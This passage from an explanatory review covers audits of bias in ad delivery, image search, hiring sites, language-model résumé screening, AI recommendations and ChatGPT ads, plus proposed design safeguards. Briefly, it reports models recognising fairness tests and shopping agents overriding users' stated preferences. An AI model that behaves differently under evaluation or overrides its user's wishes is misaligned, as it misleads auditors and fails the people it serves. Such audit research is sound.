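The speed of that change suggested that Facebook was sorting the pictures automatically instead of waiting for people to respond. Ali and colleagues tested this with pictures that people could not see. They chose five pictures they expected to appeal mainly to men and five they expected to appeal mainly to women, then made a 98% transparent copy of each. The file still contained the picture, but a viewer saw only a white square.

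They ran all 20 versions alongside five blank pictures, with the same text, link and budget. When they used the phone-number audiences, men made up about 43% of the people who saw the invisible "male" pictures and 39% of those who saw the invisible "female" ones. When they targeted all US adults, the figures were roughly 60% and 45%. In both tests, the audiences of the invisible pictures did not differ significantly from those of the visible originals.

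Viewers can't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the pictures and used them to choose the audience. This is the study's clearest evidence that predicted relevance causes skew by itself. The evidence doesn't show how the software learned its associations. They may come from years of clicks on similar pictures, in which case the prediction still depends on users' behaviour, specifically how other people responded to other ads.

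### Feedback from clicks

Responses to a running ad can change who sees it next. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) describes how this works for the wording of ads on Google's AdSense. An advertiser can supply several versions of an ad for the same search. Google gives them equal weight at first, then shows a version more often if it attracts more clicks.

A small difference in clicks can grow quickly under such a rule. Suppose a company selling background checks supplies a neutral ad and one that asks whether the person has been arrested. When people search for one set of names, they click on each ad 2% of the time. For another set, they click on the neutral ad 2% of the time and the arrest ad 3% of the time. If Google showed each ad in proportion to its clicks in the previous round, the arrest ad's share would rise from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77% for the second set,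 and stay at 50% for the first.

In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on Reuters, a news site that carried Google's ads. She built the list from first names that earlier studies had found were given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. When she could find a photograph of someone with the name, that person was Black for 88% of the Black-identifying names and white for 96% of the white-identifying names.

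Instant Checkmate placed more ads than any other company and was the only seller of public records whose ads used the word "arrest". The table shows how many of its ads suggested an arrest.

| Website | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 291 of 488 ads (60%) | 308 of 638 ads (48%) |
| Google | 335 of 366 ads (92%) | 53 of 66 ads (80%) |

Both differences were statistically significant. The ads did not depend on whether the company had an arrest record for anyone with the name searched. Sweeney's own name produced an ad mentioning an arrest, although the company's database had no arrest record for her. The pattern had exceptions. For example, 81% of the company's ads on Reuters for the white-identifying name Dustin mentioned an arrest.

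On Google, the company's ads also appeared much more often beside search results for Black-identifying names, which the percentages don't show. They appeared 366 times for 835 Black-identifying names, but only 66 times for 1,349 white-identifying ones.

Sweeney did not establish the cause. Feedback from clicks could explain the wording if people clicked on the arrest version more often after searching for a Black-identifying name. The company could also have supplied more arrest versions for those names, though its founders told Sweeney that they gave Google the same text for groups of surnames and did not choose it by first name. She also suggested that the way Google stored ads for quick delivery might have favoured some versions. Sweeney could not test the feedback explanation because she had no record of which versions the company supplied or how often people clicked on each.

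### Real jobs and homes

The bodybuilding and cosmetics ads helped isolate causes, but few people would object to who saw them. So Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job, from lawyer to taxi driver, with ads that linked to real vacancies. They made five versions of each ad. Four showed a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and the fifth showed no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

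The audience for the lumber worker job ads was 90% male and 72% white. For supermarket cashiers, the audience was 85% female, and for taxi drivers, it was 75% Black. For janitors, it was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. The ads ran side by side, so the cost of reaching each group can't explain why the audiences differed so much between jobs.

The researchers varied the type of home and the implied price in their housing ads, and targeted equal numbers of Black and white voters. The ads' audiences ranged from 51% Black, for cheap houses to buy, to more than 72% Black, for luxury flats to rent. A generic ad that linked to Google reached an audience about as heavily Black as that of the luxury flats. Compared with that generic ad, the ad for cheap houses reached a smaller share of Black users, even though its audience was closer to the even split the researchers had targeted. The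 researchers found little skew by sex in any of the housing ads.

Global Witness's tests with ads for real vacancies, which began in Britain in 2021, found an even sharper division by sex. The ad for mechanics was shown almost entirely to men, and the ad for nursery nurses almost entirely to women. Higher prices for reaching women can't explain both results, because they would push both ads towards men.

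We can't tell from any of these job ads whether a platform is acting on assumptions about sex or on differences in training. More men than women are qualified mechanics, and the reverse is true of people qualified to look after small children, so Facebook could argue that it was finding suitable candidates. It could say the same about Ali and colleagues' ads for lawyers and nurses, but the argument is harder to make for janitors and cashiers, whose jobs usually require little formal training.

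### Jobs that need the same qualifications

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* addresses this reply by comparing similar jobs at different employers. In February 2021, its researchers ran three pairs of ads on both Facebook and LinkedIn:

- **Delivery drivers.** The paper puts men at 98% of drivers at Domino's, the pizza chain, while more than half of those at the grocery service Instacart were women.
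- **Software engineers.** Women held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix and an estimated 14% at the chip maker Nvidia.
- **Sales staff.** Women were 62% of sales workers in US jewellery shops and about 18% in car dealerships. The researchers advertised jobs at one company of each kind, Reeds Jewelers and Leith Automotive.

If a platform chose viewers by their qualifications, the two ads in each pair should have reached similar shares of women. The researchers used neutral pictures, such as company logos, and repeated each comparison with three separate audiences. They asked both platforms to look for people likely to respond.

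On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew, and each time the ad for the employer with more women reached a larger share of women. Qualifications can't easily explain this, since someone who can deliver a pizza can usually deliver groceries. LinkedIn showed no significant skew in eight of its nine comparisons. The ninth, for sales staff, was just above the threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the skew.

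The LinkedIn result is encouraging, but the samples were small. For one of the three audiences, the paper gives the number of men and women who saw each ad on LinkedIn, from which one can work out the shares:

| Job | Women's share, employer with fewer women | Women's share, employer with more women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 49% (Domino's) | 54% (Instacart) | 5 points |
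| Software engineer | 53% (Nvidia) | 53% (Netflix) | 0 points |
| Sales staff | 52% (Leith) | 46% (Reeds) | −6 points |

The differences have no consistent direction, as one would expect from chance. But with so few viewers, a gap had to be about six to eight points to count as significant, so the test could have missed a skew of a few points in any one comparison. The researchers also needed a viewer's location to infer their sex, and LinkedIn didn't reveal it for 31% to 44% of the impressions. The results rule out a skew as large as Facebook's, but they don't show that LinkedIn had none.

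The experiment could not show why the platforms differed. LinkedIn has more information about its users' careers and may rely on that instead of broader patterns of behaviour. Its users may also differ less in how they respond to job ads.

The researchers repeated the Facebook tests, this time asking the platform to show the ads to as many people as possible, whether or not they were likely to respond. The gaps between the paired ads shrank, but seven of the nine comparisons still showed a significant skew. An employer's request for applicants therefore seems to make the skew worse, but it is not the only cause. A platform can't blame the remaining skew on an advertiser's wish to find people who will click.

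### College ads and race

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the same idea to race. Black students made up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges in 2022, compared with 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have been accused of aiming their recruitment at minorities, and studies have found that their students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Seeing these colleges' ads too often may therefore put Black users at a disadvantage.

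The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six had online courses, and most accepted the great majority of applicants, so location and school grades were less likely to explain a difference. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they advertised each pair on Meta's platforms to audiences with equal numbers of Black and white voters from North Carolina. They first used neutral ads, with the same wording and a picture of the campus or logo.

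The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six comparisons, two for each pair. The difference was significant in five, the exception being one of the two comparisons between American InterContinental University and Fort Hays State University. The researchers suggest that this result was weaker because the two schools' student bodies differ less by race than those of the other pairs.

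Imana and colleagues then replaced the neutral ads with ads the colleges had used. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black people, and the public colleges' more often showed white people, so the researchers chose an example of each. The skew grew for all three pairs. In one comparison between Strayer University and Colorado State University, it rose from 7 percentage points to 11. These results reflect both the colleges' choice of pictures and Meta's response to them, so the neutral ads are better evidence about the platform, though the real ones are closer to what users normally see.

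A further test used ads for three private universities whose recruitment or marketing had come under legal scrutiny: DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser. The audiences for all three had a larger share of Black users than those for the public universities paired with them, and two of the differences were significant. In one comparison, the audience was 52% Black for DeVry and 44% Black for Colorado State.

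Because the ads were paired, neither the advertiser's targeting nor the general cost of reaching Black users can explain these gaps. The researchers chose colleges with similar admission rates, so qualifications are also an unlikely cause. But they acknowledge that they could not control for everything. Black users may have been more familiar with the for-profit colleges, or more likely to have relatives who had studied there. Either could make an ad more relevant to them, even if the familiarity came from earlier recruitment aimed at Black students.

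### Does interest explain the rest?

The tests with similar jobs and colleges make it hard to attribute all of the skew to qualifications. Differences in interest are harder to rule out. Women may be more willing to shop for groceries than to deliver pizza, for example, or may prefer working at a jewellery shop to working at a car dealership. If so, Facebook could have predicted their preferences correctly. But the same audience would result if Facebook had learned which sex usually works for each company and applied that pattern to people who would have liked either job.

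Differences in interest are clearly part of the explanation for some ads. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 45% white for a general list, 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. If musical tastes differ between the groups in roughly this way, the system was doing what listeners would want.

The evidence is less consistent for ads that offer opportunities. Men's higher click rate may help explain why the state agency's click-maximising campaign on Google was shown disproportionately to men. But Corpus and Koenecke found that women were slightly more likely than men to use the website after clicking, and the campaign that maximised this kind of use was not shown disproportionately to women. Women also clicked on the STEM ad at a higher rate than men, yet fewer women saw it.

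All these click rates come from people whom a platform had already selected. A better test of interest would be to show a job ad to a random sample of eligible men and women and compare how often each group clicked and applied. Outside researchers can't order such a sample from Facebook, because its delivery system chooses who sees even an ad set to reach as many people as possible. Meta could run the test itself. If men and women responded equally often, a difference in interest could not justify showing the ad mostly to men.

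## Do search engines, hiring sites and AI models rank groups unequally?

An ad audit counts the people who see an ad, while an audit of an image search or hiring site counts the people who appear in the results. Researchers need something to compare those results with. For pictures of an occupation, they have mostly used the occupation's workforce. For job applicants, they have compared candidates with similar records or put two different names on the same résumé.

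### Image search

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google image results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. Women were 11% of the people in the top 100 results for "CEO", compared with 27% of American chief executives, according to *Fairness in Image Search* (2023). They were 25% of the authors pictured but 56% of actual authors. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, making up 64% of those pictured. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) summarises the study as finding that Google tended to exaggerate the imbalance in occupations that people associate with one sex.

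Kay and colleagues also changed the proportions of men and women in image results for occupations. Seeing the altered results shifted people's beliefs about who does the job by about 7%, at least in the short term. People preferred pictures that matched the stereotype of the occupation, so a search engine that learns from clicks could exaggerate that stereotype.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each country, using one sample of 37 countries and another of 52. This avoided having to choose the right share of men and women for each job. The results contained more men in countries with greater gender inequality. In experiments, they then showed 395 participants results typical of a more equal or a less equal country, presented as pictures of an unfamiliar occupation.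 Those who saw mostly men were more likely to imagine a man in the job and to choose one for it.

The comparison between countries doesn't show that Google added to the imbalance, because the pictures that people publish in a less equal country may already contain more men. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault et al., 2024) examined 3,495 occupations and social roles in more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, and in billions of words of text. Women were more under-represented in the images than in the text, US census data or public opinion. The pattern also appeared outside Google, so Google's ranking can't be the only cause. In an experiment, people who looked up pictures of occupations on Google came away with more strongly gendered beliefs than people who looked up written descriptions, which suggests that the format also affects users.

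Counting men and women can miss other distortions. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault et al., 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that the women in them looked younger than the men. The difference was largest for well-paid, high-status occupations, although census data show no such age gap in the US workforce. A page of results could therefore be half women and still suggest that the senior people are men. ChatGPT showed a similar pattern when asked to write résumés, making women younger and less experienced, and it rated older men higher when asked to assess résumés.

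Much less research covers race in image results. Search suggestions, the phrases that appear as someone types, may also be biased, but the evidence is inconsistent. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) looked for differences between groups of politicians but did not confirm those found in earlier studies.

### Hiring and freelance sites

For *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Hannák and colleagues collected about 13,500 worker profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire help with errands and repairs, and Fiverr, where freelancers sell services such as design. On both sites, workers' apparent sex and race were correlated with customers' evaluations of them. On TaskRabbit, they were also correlated with workers' positions in the search results, although the groups that ranked lower varied from city to city.

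A correlation of this kind can arise even if the ranking program doesn't use race. If prejudiced customers give Black workers worse reviews and the site ranks workers by reviews, that prejudice will affect the ranking. The effect may then reinforce itself, because workers who appear lower get fewer jobs and so fewer chances to earn good reviews.

The gaps were smaller on sites where recruiters search for résumés. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, collected results for 35 job titles in 20 US cities from Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. Among about 855,000 candidates, women ranked slightly below men whose profiles were otherwise similar. The researchers also ran controlled experiments and found no sign that the sites used a candidate's inferred sex directly. The gap probably came from other information that differs between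 men and women, some of which the researchers may not have been able to see.

With so many candidates, a study can detect differences too small to matter to most of them. But near the top of a list, dropping even one or two places can mean a candidate gets much less attention.

### Language models that screen résumés

Employers can now use language models to score applications, decide whom to interview or summarise files for recruiters. Yashwant and colleagues recount an early warning about bias in a different kind of hiring software. In 2018 Reuters reported that an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

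Most tests of language models borrow a method from labour economists, who send employers matching applications under different names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) applied it to three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with women in only 11%. These percentages don't measure how large the differences were.

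Later results look very different. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US job postings. For each posting, they created four pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. They asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview.

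GPT-3.5, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Human recruiters showed a similar gap in a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, where employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 points less often. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. Gao and colleagues use the same experiment's figure of 1.6 points, which adjusts for differences between employers and occupations.

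Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names over white names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. The results for sex were similar, as the table shows for six of the models.

| Model | Race: who got more interviews | Sex: who got more interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White names, by 2.12 points | Men, by 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Women, by 5.80 points |
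| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, by 1.04 points | Women, by 2.12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black names, by 0.67 points | Women, by 0.18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names, by 0.37 points | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove one bias from models created the opposite bias, and that newer methods may be moving models towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and their only evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5. Whatever the cause, rejecting men because of their names is as unjustified as rejecting women because of theirs.

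Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear gap in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage, then had the models score each applicant from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision, and rank applicants in groups of four. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Averaged across the five models, callback rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, and the margin of error excludes an average gap much above half a point. An individual model could still have a larger gap.

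Results are similar for names from other countries. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used Indian first names and surnames to make 80 versions of each résumé and found no overall difference in scores linked to names, though there may have been one for some combinations of model and job. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the direction of the difference depended on both the model and the résumé. One version of Gemini gave a poorly qualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had no name. Comparing only men's and women's names could miss this effect.

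### Salaries and summaries

A model that selects men and women for interviews equally often may still suggest different salaries for them. Keita and colleagues asked five models, most of them fairly old, to suggest a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. They made a male and a female version of each résumé for each of six ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 2.8%. With GPT-4o mini, the difference was $899 a year.

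Wording also contributed to the gap. To imitate the way people describe men and women, the researchers had added words such as "decisive" to the men's versions and "empathetic" to the women's. They then tested the wording and the names separately on 300 résumés, using four models and two prompts, one describing an ordinary recruiter and the other a senior expert with fairness training. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and prompt. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four, three of them with the ordinary recruiter. Where that effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

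AI-written résumé summaries can also pass bias on to hiring decisions. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries by four models. Changing the applicant's name had little effect on the facts in a summary, but it slightly changed the evaluative language, mainly in the most extreme cases. When a language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, names made those decisions less stable in both directions, without consistently penalising one group. Such a system could pass an audit of group averages even though some applicants' results depended on their names.

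### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers test them.

A model may favor different groups in different tasks. A DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' experiment accepted women more often than men, while one in Keita and colleagues' experiment gave men higher salaries. The experiments asked different questions, though they may also have used different versions of the model. Vohra and Ravikiran describe an earlier experiment by other researchers in which some groups did better in a hiring choice but worse in a salary estimate. A test of interview decisions therefore can't show that a model will suggest fair salaries.

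**Single scores and ranked lists.** A 2026 experiment on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when they scored requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it. But they let the models declare ties, while the original experiment may have forced a strict order.

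When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as tied every time. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A test with identical applications therefore can't show whether a model would favour one group in a real pool, where candidates differ. To test this, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications and rotate the names among them.

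The order of the applications also affected the ranking. The first candidate in the prompt gained about 0.11 places in a list of four, which was at least as large as any measured effect of race. This adds noise to an audit that rotates the order. In a real system, it could cause bias, for example if an employer gave the model a list that already had men at the top.

**What a name signals.** Names can suggest class, education or nationality as well as race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla and colleagues (2026) do not interpret results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because such names may also lead a model to make assumptions about immigration status. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports separate evidence that models respond to signs of wealth. In 325,000 experiments, AI agents that shopped or chose services for a user inferred the user's wealth from other personal information and tended to choose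 more expensive products for richer people, even against the user's stated preferences.

Suppose a model gives lower scores to applicants whose names it associates with poverty, and Black people are more likely to have those names. Someone studying prejudice would want to separate the effect of class from that of race. An applicant may care less about the distinction, because penalizing a sign of class can still be indirect racial discrimination.

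Other cues can produce different results. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare several ways of signalling the same group. Their paper, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that the cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways and that the apparent bias could change direction with the cue. For instance, a model's answers may change with dialect but not with names. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which writing in African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs.

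The comparison group can be unclear too. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify each applicant's ethnic group, the models identified the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8% of the time. For the white versions, they usually answered that the group couldn't be determined. So a measured gap between Black and white applicants may partly be a gap between applicants who mention their background and those who don't.

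Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title, a company, a place and a date, but not the full job description a real employer would supply. Karvonen and Marks (2025, summarised by Keita and colleagues) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working when a hiring task included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. This is four times the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test. It suggests that a model that shows little bias on a short prompt may show more in practice.

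Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of an obvious name-swapping task, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. With more varied applications, the models did so only 2% of the time. The researchers could not establish whether recognising a test changed the models' decisions.

**Chance and unequal samples.** By chance alone, the gap between the highest and lowest averages among four groups will be almost twice as large as the gap between two groups. An auditor who reports only the largest gap can therefore mistake noise for bias. Unequal samples almost misled Vohra and Ravikiran. In one of their side tests, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower after the prompt was reworded, but the names had been attached to different sets of applications. The effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers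 compared similar applications.

### A test for applicant tracking systems

Employers use applicant tracking systems to store, search and rank applications. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, published a way to test such systems in August 2026. It is a counterfactual test, meaning that it asks how a candidate would have ranked with different personal traits. In their example, it works as follows:

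1. A language model writes 100 résumés without names, ages or other personal traits. Some fit the job and others deliberately don't, so that the test can detect both qualified people who fall and unqualified people who rise.
2. The model makes nine further versions of each résumé. It is told to keep the skills and experience the same while adding signs of sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, languages and distance from work.
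3. Other models translate the résumés and note which protected traits a reader could infer.
4. A model extracts the role, skills, education and similar details from each résumé and from the job description. An embedding model turns these details into numbers, and candidates score higher the more closely their numbers match the job's.
5. The software ranks the 100 candidates for each of five jobs, separately for each version. All the neutral résumés compete with each other, for example, and so do all those of older women with a disability.
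6. The software compares each version with the neutral one, using nine measures, and marks every result "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four were marked for investigation and none failed. Average scores changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but candidates moved an average of four to five places out of 100, and between 8% and 16% of those in the top ten dropped out of it.

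The version describing an older woman with a disability moved the most, by 5.3 places, which was over the limit of 5. Her scores were slightly higher than the neutral candidate's, so this result isn't evidence of a penalty. The other three results marked for investigation were about ranking quality.

The method is easy to repeat whenever a company updates its software, but it makes some kinds of bias hard to detect. Each version is ranked separately, so older women are compared only with each other, and an equal deduction from every older woman's score would not change their order. Comparing scores could reveal the penalty, but the measures based on rank would not. In a real pool, where older women compete with everyone else, the penalty would move them down the list.

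This also affects the test's use of the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which regulators look more closely at a hiring practice if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. In the test, every version has the same selection rate by design, ten out of 100. Yashwant and colleagues instead apply the 80% limit to the share of the original top ten who keep their place, which measures stability.

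The test also lacks a second neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the movement may come from small wording changes unrelated to personal traits. The paper describes changing one trait at a time, but most versions in the example change several. If the older woman with a disability had done badly, the test could not have shown which trait was responsible.

Finally, extracting the details in step 4 may remove many of the signals before the ranking begins, since a name or an age is not a skill. That could be a useful but imperfect protection in a real system. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work showing that a résumé's prose can reveal personal traits even after someone has removed the obvious identifiers. The example used invented résumés, a single run and no employer's system, so its 86 passes are not evidence that commercial systems treat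 applicants equally.

### Recommendations from AI assistants

Doctors may not know that an AI assistant ranked them when a user asked it for a recommendation. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, had seven models choose among five invented family doctors. They randomly varied each doctor's name, patient rating, fee and other details so they could measure the effect of each detail separately.

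Ratings and fees mattered most. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31 percentage points, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 reduced it by 20. A woman's name added 2.5 points compared with a man's, and Black, Hispanic and South Asian names added between 1.3 and 2.9 points compared with white names. These advantages are noticeable because the average chance was only about 20%, with five doctors to choose from. The advantages from names had about the same effect as lowering the fee by $7 to $14, while being first on the list had the same effect as lowering it by $11.

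Sex or ethnicity appeared in no more than 0.03% of the reasons the models gave, so a patient who asked for an explanation would not have learned about the effect. Six of the seven models were small enough to run on a personal computer, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini. Unlike many assistants, none of them searched the web. The results may not apply to the larger models behind popular assistants.

Assistants can also vary their advice by the traits of the person asking. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that product suggestions differed significantly when users stated their sex or race. As with the ad for bodybuilding supplements, a difference in suggested products may be harmless, but a difference in recommended loans or careers is harder to defend.

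*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) describes research on AI-written search answers as limited. The earlier work it reviews covers problems such as inaccurate citations, misleading questions and a tendency to confirm what the user already believes. That work does not show whether AI answers about local lawyers or employers, for example, treat protected groups equally.

### Ads in AI assistants

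Ads in assistants are newer still. OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the current conversation and, if the user allows it, to some information from their wider use of the service, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The company doesn't show ads to Plus, Pro or business subscribers, or to users it identifies as under 18. By August 2026 it had launched ads in several countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

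At least one audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa (August 2026), has examined who sees these ads. Communicate Online reports the main results in *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers created 91 fake accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, much as Morosini and colleagues used invented users on X. The accounts received 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations.

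Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, whatever their race. The odds fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, so an account with $20,000 more had odds about a third lower. The researchers could not establish the reason. Advertisers may have wanted to reach poorer users, or the kinds of conversation may have differed between accounts. The gap could be wider among real users, because those who can afford a Plus subscription avoid the ads.

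The audit found no significant difference by race, but the researchers caution that their sample was too small to settle the question. Receiving more ads also doesn't necessarily put someone at a disadvantage. That depends on what the ads offer, and these were mostly for consumer goods.

There is some reason to check ads for jobs, housing and credit separately. Researchers at Microsoft used invented searches on these topics to test two language models that judge how well an ad fits a search (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*). Some of the judgments followed common stereotypes, especially about which sex does which job. If an ad platform used such judgments to choose its ads, an advertiser's neutral targeting would not prevent the choices from following the same stereotypes. Testing for this in ChatGPT would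 require paired job ads like those researchers have run on Facebook.

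## Which design principles have been proposed to avoid unjustified bias?

Audits usually find bias only after a system has affected people. Researchers, regulators and professional bodies have therefore proposed rules for preventing it at the design stage. Some of these rules conflict, because following the simplest one means discarding information that most of the others require.

### Keep protected traits out of the model

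One proposed principle is that a model should not receive anyone's sex, race or age. Facebook adopted a version of it for housing, job and credit ads after its 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. Its Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled those on an advertiser's list, and the new version for these ads, Special Ad Audiences, did so without using age, sex and some other profile fields. The US housing department proposed a similar rule that year, which would have given companies a defence against disparate impact claims if their models served a valid predictive purpose and did not rely on protected traits or close substitutes for them.

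Proxies defeat this approach, and no single proxy has to be strong. Suppose ten habits, such as following a certain page, are each one and a half times as common among women as among men, and are unrelated to one another within each sex. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the odds that someone with all ten habits is a woman are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. A model that selects people similar to those on a list of women will detect these habits without any record of sex.

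Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of Facebook's change in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, each with a different share of men. They used Facebook's old and new tools to build an audience from every list, and showed all the audiences the same ad for Google's search page. With a list of only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad were women under the old tool and 91.2% under the new one. With a list of only men, the audience was more than 99% men under the old tool and more than 95% under the new one. Lists of voters aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22 under both tools.

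The researchers tested for racial skew by using Facebook's audience size estimates to calculate how much audiences overlapped with lists of North Carolina voters. The Special Ad audience built from 10,000 Black voters included 62% of a larger list of Black voters and 12% of a list of white voters, compared with 61% and 16% for the Lookalike audience. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the newer Special Ad tool showed slightly less racial skew than the Lookalike tool. These results cover only voters whose race was known, who made up a small part of each audience.

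Removing the traits reduced the skew by sex a little, and it stops a model from using sex directly. Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse Facebook of building the tool badly. The housing department's version would have gone further by also excluding close substitutes for the traits, but a model can combine many weak proxies that aren't close substitutes individually.

### Measure outcomes by group

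Removing a trait may leave the skew in place, so a company has to check the results, which requires knowing or estimating people's groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) would require such checks of companies that use predictive models for jobs, housing or credit. These companies would compare results across groups before launch and continue to do so afterwards. An ad platform, for example, could regularly compare women's share of the people who see job ads with their share of the people eligible to see them. The audit of Special Ad Audiences is good evidence for this principle, because nobody could have shown that the tool had failed without data on sex and race.

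Labelling people by sex or race intrudes on their privacy. Corpus and Koenecke object that platforms' labels take away people's control over how a company classifies them and force everyone labelled into one of two sexes. But they point out that without such labels, some people would keep missing information about opportunities and nobody would correct this. Platforms already infer sex because advertisers pay for targeting, so forbidding its use in audits would lose the benefit without removing the intrusion. This argument is weaker for race, which a company might record only for the audit. Black and colleagues would require companies to protect the data and limit its use for other purposes.

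Adjusting ad bids by race also carries a legal risk. The EU's Racial Equality Directive, quoted in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), defines direct discrimination by race in the same way as Directive 2006/54 defines it by sex. If a platform raised an employer's bid whenever the viewer was Black, to even out the ad's audience, a white viewer who would otherwise have seen the ad could complain of direct discrimination.

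One argument is that using group data to measure a model's effects differs from using it to make decisions about people. A company can use the data to compare several finished models, then deploy one that scores everybody without using their group membership. This applies the same rule to everyone, although a sceptic may object that the company still chose the model for its effect on a group.

Meta uses a different separation in its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids to bring an ad's audience closer to a baseline. Imana and colleagues explain that the part that adjusts the bids receives the latest measured gap and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. The failure of Special Ad Audiences makes this separation less convincing, because a model that can infer sex well enough to keep an ad from women can also infer it well enough to favour them.

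Another defence is that the correction only removes an advantage the skew created. This defence is persuasive when the platform caused the gap, but less so when the gap reflects differences in what people want.

### Fix the baseline and the acceptable gap before launch

The list of six job applicants passed some fairness tests and failed others, so a company that chooses its test after seeing the results can pick one that its system passes. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) advises developers to identify the people with a stake in a system and set acceptance criteria from the start.

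Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department sets such criteria for housing ads. The baseline for each ad is each group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days. The settlement requires a set percentage of housing ads to be within 10 percentage points of this baseline, and a lower percentage to be within 5.

The baseline is measured in impressions instead of reach. If women are half of the eligible audience but see 60% of the ads because they use the apps more, the baseline is 60% women.

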